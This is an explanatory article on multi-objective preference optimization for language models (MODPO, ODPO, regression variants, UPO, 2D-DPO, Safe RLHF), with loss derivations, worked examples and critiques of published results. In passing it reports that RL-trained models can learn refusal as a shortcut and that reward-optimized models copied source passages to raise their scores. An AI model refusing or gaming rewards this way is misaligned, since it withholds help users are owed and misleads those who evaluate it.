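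r₁(x,y) = (1/w₁) · ( β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − w₂r₂(x,y) + β log Z(x) )

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in r₁ between two responses to the same prompt, and there the Z(x) terms cancel as they did in DPO. Putting that difference into the usual loss gives the MODPO loss:

−log σ( z_w/w₁ − (w₂/w₁) · [r₂(x,y_w) − r₂(x,y_l)] )

The second term is the margin. With more than two objectives, it is the sum of each other objective's weight times its reward gap, all divided by w₁.

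The expression inside σ takes the language model's overall lead for one response over the other, subtracts the part that harmlessness accounts for, and rescales the rest. The result is the helpfulness gap that the model currently implies, which the loss compares with the helpfulness labels.

For the example pair, the implied helpfulness gap is (z + 1)/0.75, where z is again the implicit reward of A minus that of B. For an indifferent model, z = 0 and the implied gap is 1.33 in favor of A, which is the lead needed to cancel a harmlessness gap of 4 at these weights. The true helpfulness gap is only 1, so z has to fall until (z + 1)/0.75 = 1. This gives z = −0.25, the same lead for B as in multi-objective RLHF.

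### Two stages and two lines of code

The procedure has two stages:

1. Train a reward model for every objective except the one that supplies the labels, or use existing ones.
2. For each choice of weights, train a language model with the MODPO loss on the labelled dataset.

Zhou and colleagues' implementation needs two lines beyond an ordinary DPO loss. In simplified form, they are:

```
margin = (scores[win] - scores[lose]) @ other_weights
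logits = (beta * (policy_ratio - ref_ratio) - margin) / label_weight
```

DPO code already computes the two ratios, which are the log-probability differences between the winner and the loser under the trained model and under the reference model. The responses are fixed, so a developer can score them once and reuse the scores for every weighting.

The scores can come from a classifier, a program or a learned reward model. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on the harmlessness labels and used the resulting model's implicit reward as r₂. The unknown constant in an implicit reward cancels because the margin compares two responses to the same prompt. The MODPO loss divides by w₁, so it can't train a model with all the weight on harmlessness, but the DPO model trained on the harmlessness labels already covers that case.

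MODPO suits developers whose helpfulness and safety labels come from different pairs. Its harmlessness model scores the responses in the helpfulness dataset, so the loss can trade off both objectives on each of those pairs. Loss weighting can't do this because each pair has only one type of label. But MODPO needs the harmlessness model to be accurate on responses it may not have seen in training.

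MODPO's loss function takes the weights as an input, and Zhou and colleagues say that developers can train the margin reward models once for all weightings or take them from public sources. This contradicts Chen and colleagues, who developed RACO. They write that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weightings, and their comparison of methods marks it as unable to take weights from the user. Each new weighting does require a new language model, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an implicit reward model for the combined objectives. That description may explain the confusion.

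Chen and colleagues are right that MODPO is not reward-free. But their experiments compare RACO only with loss weighting and AMoPO, so they provide no evidence that RACO beats MODPO.

### Why the new form loses nothing

MODPO represents the helpfulness reward as a log ratio minus another reward. Zhou and colleagues give a short proof that every reward function can be written this way, so the form doesn't exclude the correct one.

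Call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal language model. The claim is that for any reward r and any function g(x,y), there is a model π for which β log(π/π_ref) − g is equivalent to r. The proof takes three steps:

1. Add the two functions to form a new reward, r + g.
2. Apply DPO's formula to the new reward: r + g = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), where π is the optimal model for r + g.
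3. Rearrange: r − β log Z(x) = β log(π/π_ref) − g.

The left side differs from r only by a term that depends on the prompt, so the two are equivalent. Replacing β with β/w₁ and g with (w₂/w₁)r₂ gives MODPO's expression. A search over language models therefore covers every helpfulness reward that a separate reward model could learn. When the fitted helpfulness reward is the right one, the corresponding language model is optimal for the weighted sum.

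Because g can be any function, the margin doesn't have to be linear in the other rewards. A developer could, for example, heavily penalize every response with a safety score below 0.15. This still wouldn't reproduce Meta's rule for Llama 2 exactly, because in MODPO helpfulness always adds to the total.

The proof does not cover errors in r₂. If the harmlessness model estimates the gap on the example pair as 3 instead of 4, the optimum moves from −0.25 to 0 and the preference for B disappears. The same error occurs in multi-objective RLHF with the same reward model, so it is not a reason to prefer either method.

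The labels fix the scale of r₁, because the Bradley-Terry model ties each gap in r₁ to the share of raters who prefer one response over the other, but the other rewards have whatever scale their scorer uses. A toxicity classifier that returns a probability can't produce a gap above 1, so with weights of 0.75 on r₁ and 0.25 on toxicity, it can change z by at most 0.25. A developer who wants toxicity to override helpfulness has to rescale the score or shift much more of the weight to toxicity.

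### The vanishing-gradient objection

Badrinath and colleagues argue that MODPO fails when the other rewards strongly contradict the labels. They look at its gradient, which for each pair raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The margin changes the size of this update but not its direction. They conclude that the model can't learn the objective if the other rewards favour the rejected response strongly enough, because the update then shrinks towards zero.

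Their description of a single labelled pair is correct. Suppose a rater marks A as more helpful. The margin is

(0.25/0.75) × (−4) = −1.33

and the push towards A at the start of training has a weight of σ(−1.33) = 0.21, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. (All pushes also have a common factor of 1/w₁, which doesn't affect the comparison between labels.) The harmlessness model strongly prefers B, but the label still moves the model towards A, only more slowly.

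The conclusion doesn't follow, because some raters choose B. For that label the margin is +1.33, and the push towards B has a weight of 0.79. Under Bradley-Terry, a helpfulness gap of 1 produces 73% of labels for A and 27% for B. The average pushes are then

- towards A: 0.73 × 0.21 = 0.15
- towards B: 0.27 × 0.79 = 0.21

The net push favours B, although almost three quarters of the labels favour A. It continues until B leads by 0.25, where the two sides balance.

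The shrinking push makes this possible. If harmlessness favoured B by 40 instead of 4, the push from each label for A would be about two millionths and from each label for B almost 1, so the model would move quickly towards B, as it should.

Badrinath and colleagues are right when a pair has a single label for A and no contrary label. The loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so the harmlessness reward can slow that growth but never reverse it. This is a serious concern in practice because most datasets have one label per pair, so the contrary labels have to come from similar pairs. Among five similar pairs with a helpfulness gap of 1, there is a 21% chance that all five labels favour the more helpful response. Among ten, the chance is 4%.

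Multi-objective RLHF doesn't fully avoid this problem. If its helpfulness reward model were trained on one label for A, the reward gap would also grow without limit, and A would eventually win. The methods differ if training stops early. The RLHF reward model starts with a helpfulness gap near 0, so harmlessness decides the weighted sum and B wins. MODPO starts from an indifferent language model, and every step on that label moves it towards A. With few labels, the two methods can therefore err in opposite directions even though they share an optimum.

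Which objective supplies the labels also matters more than the theory suggests. If the harmlessness labels train the language model and a helpfulness model supplies the margin, the optimum is still −0.25. But 98% of harmlessness labels on pairs like this favour B, so there is a 70% chance that none of the labels on 20 such pairs favours A. The language model would then keep increasing B's lead. It seems safer to take the labels from an objective on which raters often disagree and to use a reward model for the one on which they nearly always agree, particularly if that reward model was trained on ratings.

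Zhou and colleagues didn't see such an effect on BeaverTails. They compared three combinations of dataset order and type of margin reward model, and none was clearly best.

The equivalence with multi-objective RLHF therefore approximately holds when the labels disagree about as often as Bradley-Terry predicts, the other rewards are accurate on the labelled responses, and training runs close to convergence. These conditions are harder to meet when w₁ is very small. At w₁ = 0.05, the margin for a label of A on the example pair is −76, and the outcome depends entirely on the minority of labels that favour B.

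### What the original experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO in 2023 and 2024 on models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and dated by current standards. Their safety experiments started from a reproduction of Stanford's Alpaca and used 10,000 BeaverTails pairs, 80% of them for training. They trained one model for each of six weightings, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness.

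In one version of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human raters with two public reward models. They used these models both to relabel the pairs and to score the trained language models, so they could measure the true rewards directly. At both values of beta they tried, 0.1 and 0.5, MODPO's trade-off curve was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RLHF had this advantage because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to refuse to answer as a shortcut.

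They also treated distance from the reference model as a drawback. At beta 0.1, the two methods moved the model about equally far to achieve their gains. At beta 0.5, MODPO had a larger advantage but also moved the model somewhat farther from the reference.

MODPO beat loss weighting at both settings. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to learning one objective at a time, which they think is easier than learning two at once from noisy labels. Another likely cause is that the two methods have different optima, since the test measured rewards. MODPO also beat DPO soups, which trains one DPO model per objective and averages their parameters.

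These results bear on the vanishing-gradient objection because each pair had only one label per objective, so the contrary labels that MODPO needs had to come from other pairs. MODPO still matched RLHF, which suggests that the 8,000 training pairs contained enough contrary labels, at least for these two objectives.

With the original human labels, GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness and GPT-4 judged harmlessness, each comparing responses with those of the starting model. MODPO again had a better trade-off curve than multi-objective RLHF. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluators.

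The second task was answering questions from Wikipedia passages. The dataset, QA-Feedback, has human preferences between answers and separate annotations of irrelevant, false and missing content. Public reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness already existed, so the researchers skipped the first stage and combined the preference labels with one of these models at a time. MODPO consistently beat multi-objective RLHF at a similar distance from the reference model.

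The advantage was smaller for completeness, which is rewarded with a continuous score. The other two rewards give +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, and Zhou and colleagues think these abrupt values add noise to reinforcement learning.

The reward models in this task were also used to evaluate the answers, so the results measure how well each method optimised the scores, not necessarily how good the answers were. Some models with a high weight on factuality or completeness simply copied text from the passage. Training with a margin, like RLHF, passes the reward model's flaws on to the trained model.

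An experiment with three objectives combined relevance, factuality and human preference, with weights in steps of one third. MODPO's curve was clearly better than multi-objective RLHF's. Another experiment combined relevance, factuality and completeness without any human preferences. It used a variant with random labels, which the next section explains.

MODPO was also much cheaper, since it needs no sampling during training and no value network. This table gives the GPU hours for training one language model:

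| Task | MODPO | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

The ratio is about 3.5 on both tasks. It applies to the reinforcement learning setup of that period, so the saving may be different with newer algorithms.

In these experiments, MODPO and DPO reach similar training accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the margin doesn't destabilise training. For MODPO, this accuracy measures how often the implied reward for the labelled objective agrees with the labels. High accuracy means that the model has fitted that one objective, but it is little evidence that the trade-off is right.

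### A less favourable later comparison

Badrinath and colleagues later tested MODPO on five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. They trained on general dialogue data and added two automatic rewards, a safety score from a toxicity classifier and a readability score that favours simpler text. The table gives averages over the five models. A violation is a response that was less safe than the dataset's preferred response in one of the six safety categories.

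| | Win rate against preferred response | Violations, riskiest 10% of prompts | Violations, riskiest 20% | Readability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.4% | 36.2% | 35.6% | 0.49 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 46.8% | 0.31 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 47.9% | 0.32 |

MODPO performed almost the same as DPO, which ignores the two added rewards, and both did worse than the starting model on every measure. Badrinath and colleagues' own method, UPO, did better on all of them. It trains on the scores of individual responses, so it belongs in the next section.

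They offer several explanations. Fewer than 5% of the training responses were unsafe, so the safety reward was nearly constant. The preferred response was also less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs and less readable in 54.1%. (The safety figure counts differences in classifier probability as small as 0.001, so many of these conflicts must be trivial.) They add that Zhou and colleagues had reward models trained on expert annotations of the same dataset, which developers often lack.

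The vanishing gradient probably wasn't the cause. The added reward was 0.95 times the safety score plus 0.05 times the readability score, and both scores lie between 0 and 1. The reward gap between the two responses in a pair therefore can't exceed 1, so at equal weight with the preferences it can reduce the gradient's scaling factor from 0.5 to no less than 0.27. The gradient could vanish only if the researchers had given the preferences a very small weight.

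A simpler explanation is that the margins were too small to matter. Readability could contribute at most 0.05 to a margin, while a preference shared by 73% of raters corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Readability would also have had little effect on multi-objective RLHF with the same weights and scales. The experiment is still a useful warning that a developer who plugs an unscaled classifier into MODPO may get a model that behaves almost exactly like a DPO model.

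### ODPO and the strength of a preference

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use a margin for a different purpose. They want DPO to distinguish a slight preference from a strong one within a single objective. ODPO subtracts an offset Δ from the preferred response's lead:

−log σ(z_w − Δ), where Δ = α · f(score of winner − score of loser)

The scores can come from human ratings or a classifier. The function f is increasing, and α scales the offset, so α = 0 gives plain DPO. Meta used the same idea to train the reward models for Llama 2.

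The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each reward and choosing the response with the higher total. ODPO's loss is then the negative log of the probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's by at least Δ.

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set α = 1 and used the logarithm for f. Any score gap below 1 then gives a negative offset, so the loss allows the winner's implicit reward to be slightly below the loser's. At the start of training, the gradient for a pair with score gap d has a weight of d/(1 + d). A gap of 0.01 gives a weight of about 0.01, a gap of 1 gives 0.5 as in DPO, and a gap of 4 gives 0.8. With these settings, ODPO works largely by giving almost no weight to pairs that are nearly tied.

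The tests used older and smaller models:

- **Film reviews.** GPT-2 Large learned to write positive reviews from 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs. ODPO supplied 100%, 66% and 100% of the points on the Pareto front between positive sentiment and distance from the starting model.
- **Toxicity.** With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut the toxicity of GPT-Neo 2.7B almost in half, whereas DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO largely caught up and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%.
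- **Summaries.** GPT-J 6B trained on human ratings from 1 to 7. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, ODPO beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. Only the 62% is clearly beyond chance.

Using the logarithm of the score gap helped on the film reviews. Models trained with it reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while models trained with the raw gap needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the best scaling may depend on the task.

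ODPO and MODPO have similar losses, but their margins come from different objectives. ODPO's offset comes from the same objective as the label, so it reinforces the label. If the labels varied as Bradley-Terry predicts and the offset were the raw score gap, the model would count the preference twice and its optimal lead would be double the true gap. MODPO's margin comes from the other objectives, so it can work against the label.

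ODPO therefore can't replace MODPO when objectives conflict. Suppose a developer gives each objective its own ODPO loss, with logarithmic offsets, and adds the losses with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. On the example pair, with one label per objective, the optimum puts A ahead by 0.84. That is closer to the RLHF result than loss weighting's 1.10, but it still favors the wrong response. An offset can raise a label's push to at most 1, so even a very large harmlessness gap can't overcome an objective with three times the weight.

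ODPO is better used on merged labels, where the developer picks each winner by weighted total rating and sets the offset from the difference in totals. On the example pair that difference is 0.25, so the starting push towards B is 0.2. The push shrinks to zero as the weights approach the point where the totals tie, so the switch there is less abrupt than in plain DPO, but B's lead still has no natural stopping point.

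## Training on reward scores instead of preference labels

Every method so far needs preference labels for at least one objective, but many useful signals are not preferences. A unit test shows whether code works, a toxicity classifier outputs a probability, and a reading-level formula outputs a grade level. Converting such scores to preference labels keeps only their order, so a response with a toxicity of 0.02 gets the same label whether it is compared with one at 0.03 or one at 0.95.

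Several methods avoid this by training on the scores directly. Most of them bring back the explicit reward model that DPO removed, so the only part of RLHF they drop is the reinforcement learning.

### Random labels with a real reward

MODPO puts the rewards for the other objectives in a margin, but it still needs one labelled objective. Zhou and colleagues get round this with labels that mean nothing:

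1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the starting model.
2. Pick one of them at random as the winner.
3. Compute a combined reward R for each response, such as a weighted sum of several scores.
4. Train with the MODPO loss, using the gap in R as the margin:

−log σ( z_w − [R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)] )

The random labels add a dummy objective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split of labels on every pair means that all responses to a prompt have the same reward, so the reward in the margin alone determines the optimum.

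On the example pair, R(A) − R(B) is −0.25. A label for A contributes −log σ(z + 0.25) to the loss, and a label for B contributes −log σ(−z − 0.25). With equal numbers of the two labels, the loss is lowest where σ(z + 0.25) = 0.5, which gives z = −0.25. This is the same result as multi-objective RLHF, obtained without anyone having to compare A with B.

The coin flips do add noise. If the model starts out indifferent between A and B, a label for A pushes it towards A with a weight of 0.44, and a label for B pushes it towards B with a weight of 0.56. Only the small difference between these weights carries information, so it takes about 260 random labels on similar pairs before the average push towards B is twice its standard error. A developer can remove this noise by using each pair twice, once with each response as the winner.

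Zhou and colleagues used this variant to combine relevance, factuality and completeness, and they report a better set of trade-offs than with multi-objective RLHF. However, copying the source passage raises both factuality and completeness, so the task may have had only two competing objectives. They recognised this and replaced completeness with human preferences in their other three-objective experiment.

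### Regression on the reward gaps

A developer who has scores for both responses doesn't need labels at all, even random ones. By DPO's own derivation, the optimal model satisfies z = R(A) − R(B) for every pair. Training can aim at this equation directly by minimising the squared error:

( z − [R(x,A) − R(x,B)] )²

For the example pair, the target is −0.25, and the loss is zero when z reaches it. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the target would be +0.25. Unlike the DPO loss on a single label, this loss reaches its minimum at a finite z on every pair, so longer training doesn't keep widening the winner's lead.

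R can be any function of the scores, so regression can use Meta's rule for Llama 2 exactly, which MODPO can't do with helpfulness labels. For example, two responses to an untagged prompt might both score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.14 and 0.16 for safety, on either side of the rule's threshold. The target gap before any rescaling is then 0.9 − 0.14 = 0.76 in favour of the safer response.

The scale of the scores matters as much as their order. If a unit test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the reference model gives a working program and a failing one equal probability, then at beta = 1 the working program gets only 73% of their combined probability after training. At beta = 0.1 it gets 99.995%. If both programs pass, the target gap is zero and the model should keep the reference model's odds between them, whereas a labelling scheme would have to drop the pair or choose a winner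 arbitrarily.

The random-label method is nearly the same as regression. If each pair appears with both labels, the average loss is

log(2 cosh(u/2)), where u = z − [R(x,A) − R(x,B)]

For small u this is close to log 2 + u²/8, a constant plus a squared error. For large u it grows linearly, so a scorer that wrongly reports a gap of 40 can't dominate a training step the way it would with squared error. Zhou and colleagues describe their loss as a variant of REBEL and reward model distillation, two regression methods proposed at about the same time. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) proposed reward model distillation in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimization (2025) also fits implicit reward gaps to explicit ones.

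### The costs and benefits of bringing the reward model back

Regression needs a scorer for every objective, even those that already have preference labels. A team with one helpfulness dataset and one safety dataset would first fit two reward models, as in RLHF, and any errors in them would carry over to the language model. If the helpfulness model scores A ahead by 2 instead of 1, the target for the example pair becomes +0.5 and the language model is trained to favor A. MODPO would avoid this error by using the helpfulness labels directly, although it has other problems when labels are few.

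In return, developers can do all the scoring before training. With 10,000 pairs and three scorers, they compute 60,000 scores once and reuse them for every choice of weights. This suits slow or expensive scorers, such as a long test suite or a large language model acting as judge, which could hold up reinforcement learning at every step. Developers can also inspect the scores before training. For example, they might find that the safety reward is almost constant across the dataset, in which case the model will learn little from it at any weight.

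A drawback of training on fixed responses is that the loss constrains only the ratios between their probabilities. If the dataset contains only A and B, the model can get their ratio exactly right while moving most of its probability to a third response that nobody scored.

*REBEL* (2024) addresses this by repeatedly collecting new data and solving a new regression each time. The method is still reinforcement learning in the broad sense, but it doesn't need the extra networks or the clipping that stabilise PPO. Its theoretical guarantees match the best known for reinforcement learning when the model class may not contain the true optimum. It matched, and sometimes beat, more complicated methods in tests on language modelling and image generation. *REBEL* leaves open whether a loss other than squared error would work better, and whether a preference model could replace the reward model.

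If a developer repeats the regression with the latest model as the reference, each round adds the reward gap again, and the example pair goes from −0.25 after one round to −0.5 after two. Keeping the original reference model in the loss avoids this.

Collecting new responses also takes a lot of compute. Badrinath and colleagues put REBEL's training compute at more than three times DPO's. They cite results in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 55.1% with REBEL and 42.7% with DPO, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with DPO reached 68.4%. Since training the larger model with DPO takes about as much compute as training the smaller one with REBEL, they conclude that DPO uses compute more efficiently. That conclusion holds for a developer who can choose the model size and cares only about training compute. But the larger model also takes more compute to run, and for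 a developer committed to a particular model, the relevant comparison is REBEL's 55.1% against DPO's 42.7%.

### UPO adds a second loss

Unified Preference Optimization (UPO, first called HPO), from Badrinath and colleagues, keeps the preference labels and handles the other rewards separately. It starts from the same objective as MODPO, and Badrinath and colleagues even derive MODPO's kind of loss along the way, but they consider it insufficient in practice. They instead minimise

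preference loss − γ · exp( (α/β) · [R(x,y) − V(x)] ) · log π(y|x)

The preference loss is by default the one from Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, but DPO's loss also works. The other term trains the model to imitate the responses in the dataset, with more weight on those that score well.

V(x) estimates the reward to expect on a given prompt, and the advantage, R − V, measures how much a response's reward exceeds that estimate. A small three-layer network on top of the language model computes V. Developers train this network alongside the language model with expectile regression, a squared error that penalises overestimates and underestimates differently, and they block its gradients from reaching the language model. Subtracting V keeps prompts on which every response scores well from dominating the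 training, without changing how two responses to the same prompt compare.

UPO adds about ten lines of code to KTO, and the added parts take at most 0.4% of the training time. It doesn't require pairs, so it can learn from a single scored response.

Badrinath and colleagues also argue that UPO avoids the vanishing gradient they see in MODPO, because the reward can raise or lower the weight on a rejected response independently of the chosen one. This is true, but the exponential is always positive, so the imitation term trains the model to reproduce every response in the dataset, including the toxic ones, though with less weight on those. This term makes a toxic response less likely only if better responses to similar prompts gain more probability.

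### Does the sum have the RLHF optimum?

Badrinath and colleagues give a proof that their combined objective has the same optimum as RLHF on the sum of the rewards. The proof doesn't cover the losses they train with, because it replaces the preference loss with the expected preference reward and reverses the direction of the KL divergence in the other term. These changes turn the objective into RLHF's own, except that the reference model is now the optimal model for the added rewards, so the result follows immediately. But the DPO loss differs from an expected reward in that its minimum already balances the preference reward against distance from the reference model.

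In the example pair, suppose the helpfulness labels go into the preference loss and the harmlessness scores into the imitation term, and the developer scales each so that its own minimum is the optimum for its weighted reward. Suppose also that the responses come from the reference model, as the derivation of the imitation term assumes. The helpfulness loss is then lowest at z = +0.75 and the harmlessness term at z = −1. RLHF adds these two values to get z = −0.25, whereas the sum of the losses has its minimum somewhere between them, at a point determined by γ.

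Some value of γ gives −0.25 on this pair, but it won't give RLHF's optimum on other pairs. If harmlessness favoured A instead of B, again by 4, the two losses would have their minima at +0.75 and +1. RLHF's optimum would be +1.75, but no value of γ can move the minimum of the summed losses past +1. UPO therefore finds a compromise between two models, as loss weighting does, and the claim that it reaches RLHF's optimum is wrong.

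### What UPO's tests show

UPO's results come from the same experiments in which MODPO barely differed from DPO. These used five Pythia and first-generation Llama models and an added reward weighted 95% on safety and 5% on readability. The readability score is 1 for text at or below a fourth-grade reading level, 0 for text at or above a ninth-grade level, and falls linearly in between. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones on 512 prompts. The table gives averages over the five models. The four methods listed just before UPO are forms of offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of scored responses.

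| | Judged win rate | Safety violations, riskiest 10% of prompts | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.4% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 0.31 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 0.27 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 0.32 |
| Offline PPO, preferences only | 31.7% | 36.6% | 0.40 |
| Offline PPO with added rewards | 29.4% | 37.1% | 0.41 |
| DRO-V | 29.6% | 39.2% | 0.47 |
| A-LOL | 10.9% | 67.7% | 0.39 |
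| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 0.51 |

UPO leads on all three measures, though its win rate is about the same as that of offline PPO trained on preferences alone. The safety result is biased, because the same toxicity classifier supplied the training reward and counted the violations. Badrinath and colleagues defend this as the most direct test of whether a method optimises its objective. It is a fair test of that, but it can't show whether people or other classifiers would judge the responses safer.

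Part of UPO's advantage in win rate comes from the other methods producing overly long responses on the Pythia models. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, about half the responses from DPO, KTO and A-LOL were 5 to 100 times as long as the preferred response, and the judge was told to penalise unnecessary length. With Llama 13B, KTO's win rate was 41.8% and UPO's was 44.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The safety gap remained large, with violation rates of 44.7% for KTO and 23.8% for UPO.

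The added readability reward can hardly explain why Badrinath and colleagues' method scored 0.51 on readability when KTO alone scored 0.27. Their published code weights each response by the exponential of its advantage times a temperature, which they set to 0.5. Only 5% of the reward depends on readability, so if two responses are equally safe, the more readable one gets at most 2.5% more weight. Plain imitation is a better explanation, since the starting model, which had learned by imitation, already scored 0.49.

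Another experiment by Badrinath and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they put all the weight of the added reward on readability, Llama 13B scored about 0.52, compared with 0.51 at a weight of 5%. They also tried three values of α, from 0.5 to 1, and found little difference in safety or readability. They didn't try zero, which would settle whether the reward helped because it turns the second term into unweighted imitation. The reward may still have contributed to safety, where UPO improved on the starting model by 8 points. Across a range of weightings, more weight on an objective tended to go with a better score on it, with correlations of 0.75 for readability and 0.48 for safety.

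Badrinath and colleagues ran no on-policy baseline, which would sample fresh responses during training, so their results support UPO only as an alternative to other offline methods. They estimated that such a baseline would take 26 days for Llama 13B on eight A100 GPUs, based on 2.5 minutes to generate each batch of 32 responses. Faster generation software would shorten this considerably. A developer whose DPO model produces rambling responses could reasonably add an imitation term, and should test it with and without the reward weights.

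### Scores for each sentence

All these methods give each response a single combined score, although a good answer can contain a bad sentence. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, use finer scores. They had GPT-4o rate every sentence of the responses in HelpSteer2 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each aspect. Training then works as follows:

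1. Combine the five scores for each sentence into a weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for each of the others.
2. Take the highest-scoring sentences from the preferred response and the same number of lowest-scoring sentences from the rejected one.
3. Pair them up and compute a DPO loss for each pair, multiplying each sentence's implicit reward by its score.

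The multiplier controls how strongly training acts on each sentence. The published code sets it between 1 for the worst score and 2 for the best, then rescales to keep the average strength of beta constant.

Here the score sets how strongly the loss pushes the model, whereas in regression it sets the gap the model should reach. The loss therefore doesn't have the same optimum as the weighted sum. It also needs an overall winner for each pair. If A and B are single sentences and B is the winner, the loss keeps widening B's lead without limit, as in plain DPO.

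Li and colleagues want training to push down the poor sentences in a rejected response and leave the better ones alone. But as they write the loss, a higher score means a larger multiplier in both the chosen and the rejected response, so among the selected rejected sentences, the better ones are pushed down more strongly. Selecting only the lowest-scoring sentences reduces this problem when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, but when it is shorter, all its sentences enter the loss.

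The table compares the full method with DPO and with a version that scores sentences only for helpfulness. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

| | Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen2-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.1% | 25.4% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| DPO | 29.4% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 31.7% |
| Sentence scores, helpfulness only | 29.8% | 26.7% | 31.1% | 31.8% |
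| Sentence scores, five aspects | 30.3% | 27.0% | 31.5% | 32.1% |

The full method scores highest in every column, but the four extra aspects add no more than half a point, and the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard are about ±2 points. As with AMoPO, these benchmarks don't measure the balance between aspects. Li and colleagues also scored each aspect separately for Qwen2-7B, using the same prompts that produced the training scores. Their method was best on all five, though its lead on safety and correctness was very small.

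The paper says the method adds no training stage or computing overhead, but this doesn't count the GPT-4o ratings. GPT-4o rated every sentence of every response five times. In human checks of 500 examples, the accuracy of these ratings ranged from 84.7% for completeness to 99.4% for safety.

To avoid paying for GPT-4o ratings on new data, Li and colleagues trained a reward model with 72 billion parameters to predict the sentence scores. They then used it to train Qwen2-7B, a model about a tenth its size, in three rounds. In each round, Qwen2-7B wrote four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the preferred and rejected responses were chosen using the reward model's scores. Li and colleagues averaged the sentence scores for helpfulness and correctness but used the lowest one for safety, so a single harmful sentence could determine a whole response's safety score. After three rounds, the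 model reached 30.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.3% from a single pass over the data that GPT-4o had scored.

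## Setting limits on some objectives instead of weights

A weight has no meaning apart from the scales of the rewards it multiplies. Few developers could say whether harmlessness should count for 0.25 or 0.4, but many could say how much harm they would tolerate. They can then ask for the most helpful model that stays within that limit:

maximise average r₁ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average r₂ ≥ b

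Here r₁ scores helpfulness, r₂ scores harmlessness, and b is the lowest acceptable average harmlessness score. Researchers first solved this problem with reinforcement learning and later with several extensions of DPO.

### From a limit to a weight

Setting a limit requires actual scores, not just the gaps between them. Suppose A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, while B scores 0 on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness. These scores have the same gaps as before. If the developer requires an average harmlessness score of at least 3, the model has to write B at least 75% of the time.

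The standard technique moves the limit into the objective:

average r₁ + λ · (average r₂ − b) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on harmlessness. For any fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so this is ordinary RLHF on the reward r₁ + λr₂. On the example pair, A's lead at the optimum is 1 − 4λ.

| Multiplier λ | A's lead over B | Share of B | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
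| 0 | +1.00 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.52 | −1.10 | 75% | 3.00 |
| 1 | −3.00 | 95% | 3.81 |

The model just meets the limit at λ = 0.52. A larger multiplier would sacrifice helpfulness for more harmlessness than the limit requires. If the developer required an average of only 1, the model would meet the limit with λ = 0.

Setting a limit therefore amounts to having the method find the weight. Dividing the objective by 1.52 turns λ = 0.52 into weights of 0.66 and 0.34, with beta at 0.66. The advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know these numbers. Multiplying the harmlessness scores and the limit by 10 lowers λ to 0.052 and leaves the model unchanged.

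Limits respond to scoring errors differently from fixed weights, and sometimes worse. Suppose the harmlessness scorer gives B a 5 when the true score is 4. With λ fixed at 0.52, this error raises B's share to 84%, making the model more cautious. Under a limit that requires an average of 3, the model appears to comply with only 60% B, but its true average is 2.4, so overrating safe responses loosens the limit.

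### Adjusting the multiplier during training

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) find the multiplier during reinforcement learning. Their annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each one as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks.

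Rankings alone don't fix where zero lies on the cost scale, so a second loss term uses the annotators' safety marks to push the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. In the first round of training, the sign of the cost matched those marks on 96% of test responses.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Training alternates between two updates:

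1. Sample responses and use PPO to improve the language model on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Compare a moving average of the cost with the limit. Raise λ if the cost is too high, and lower it otherwise.

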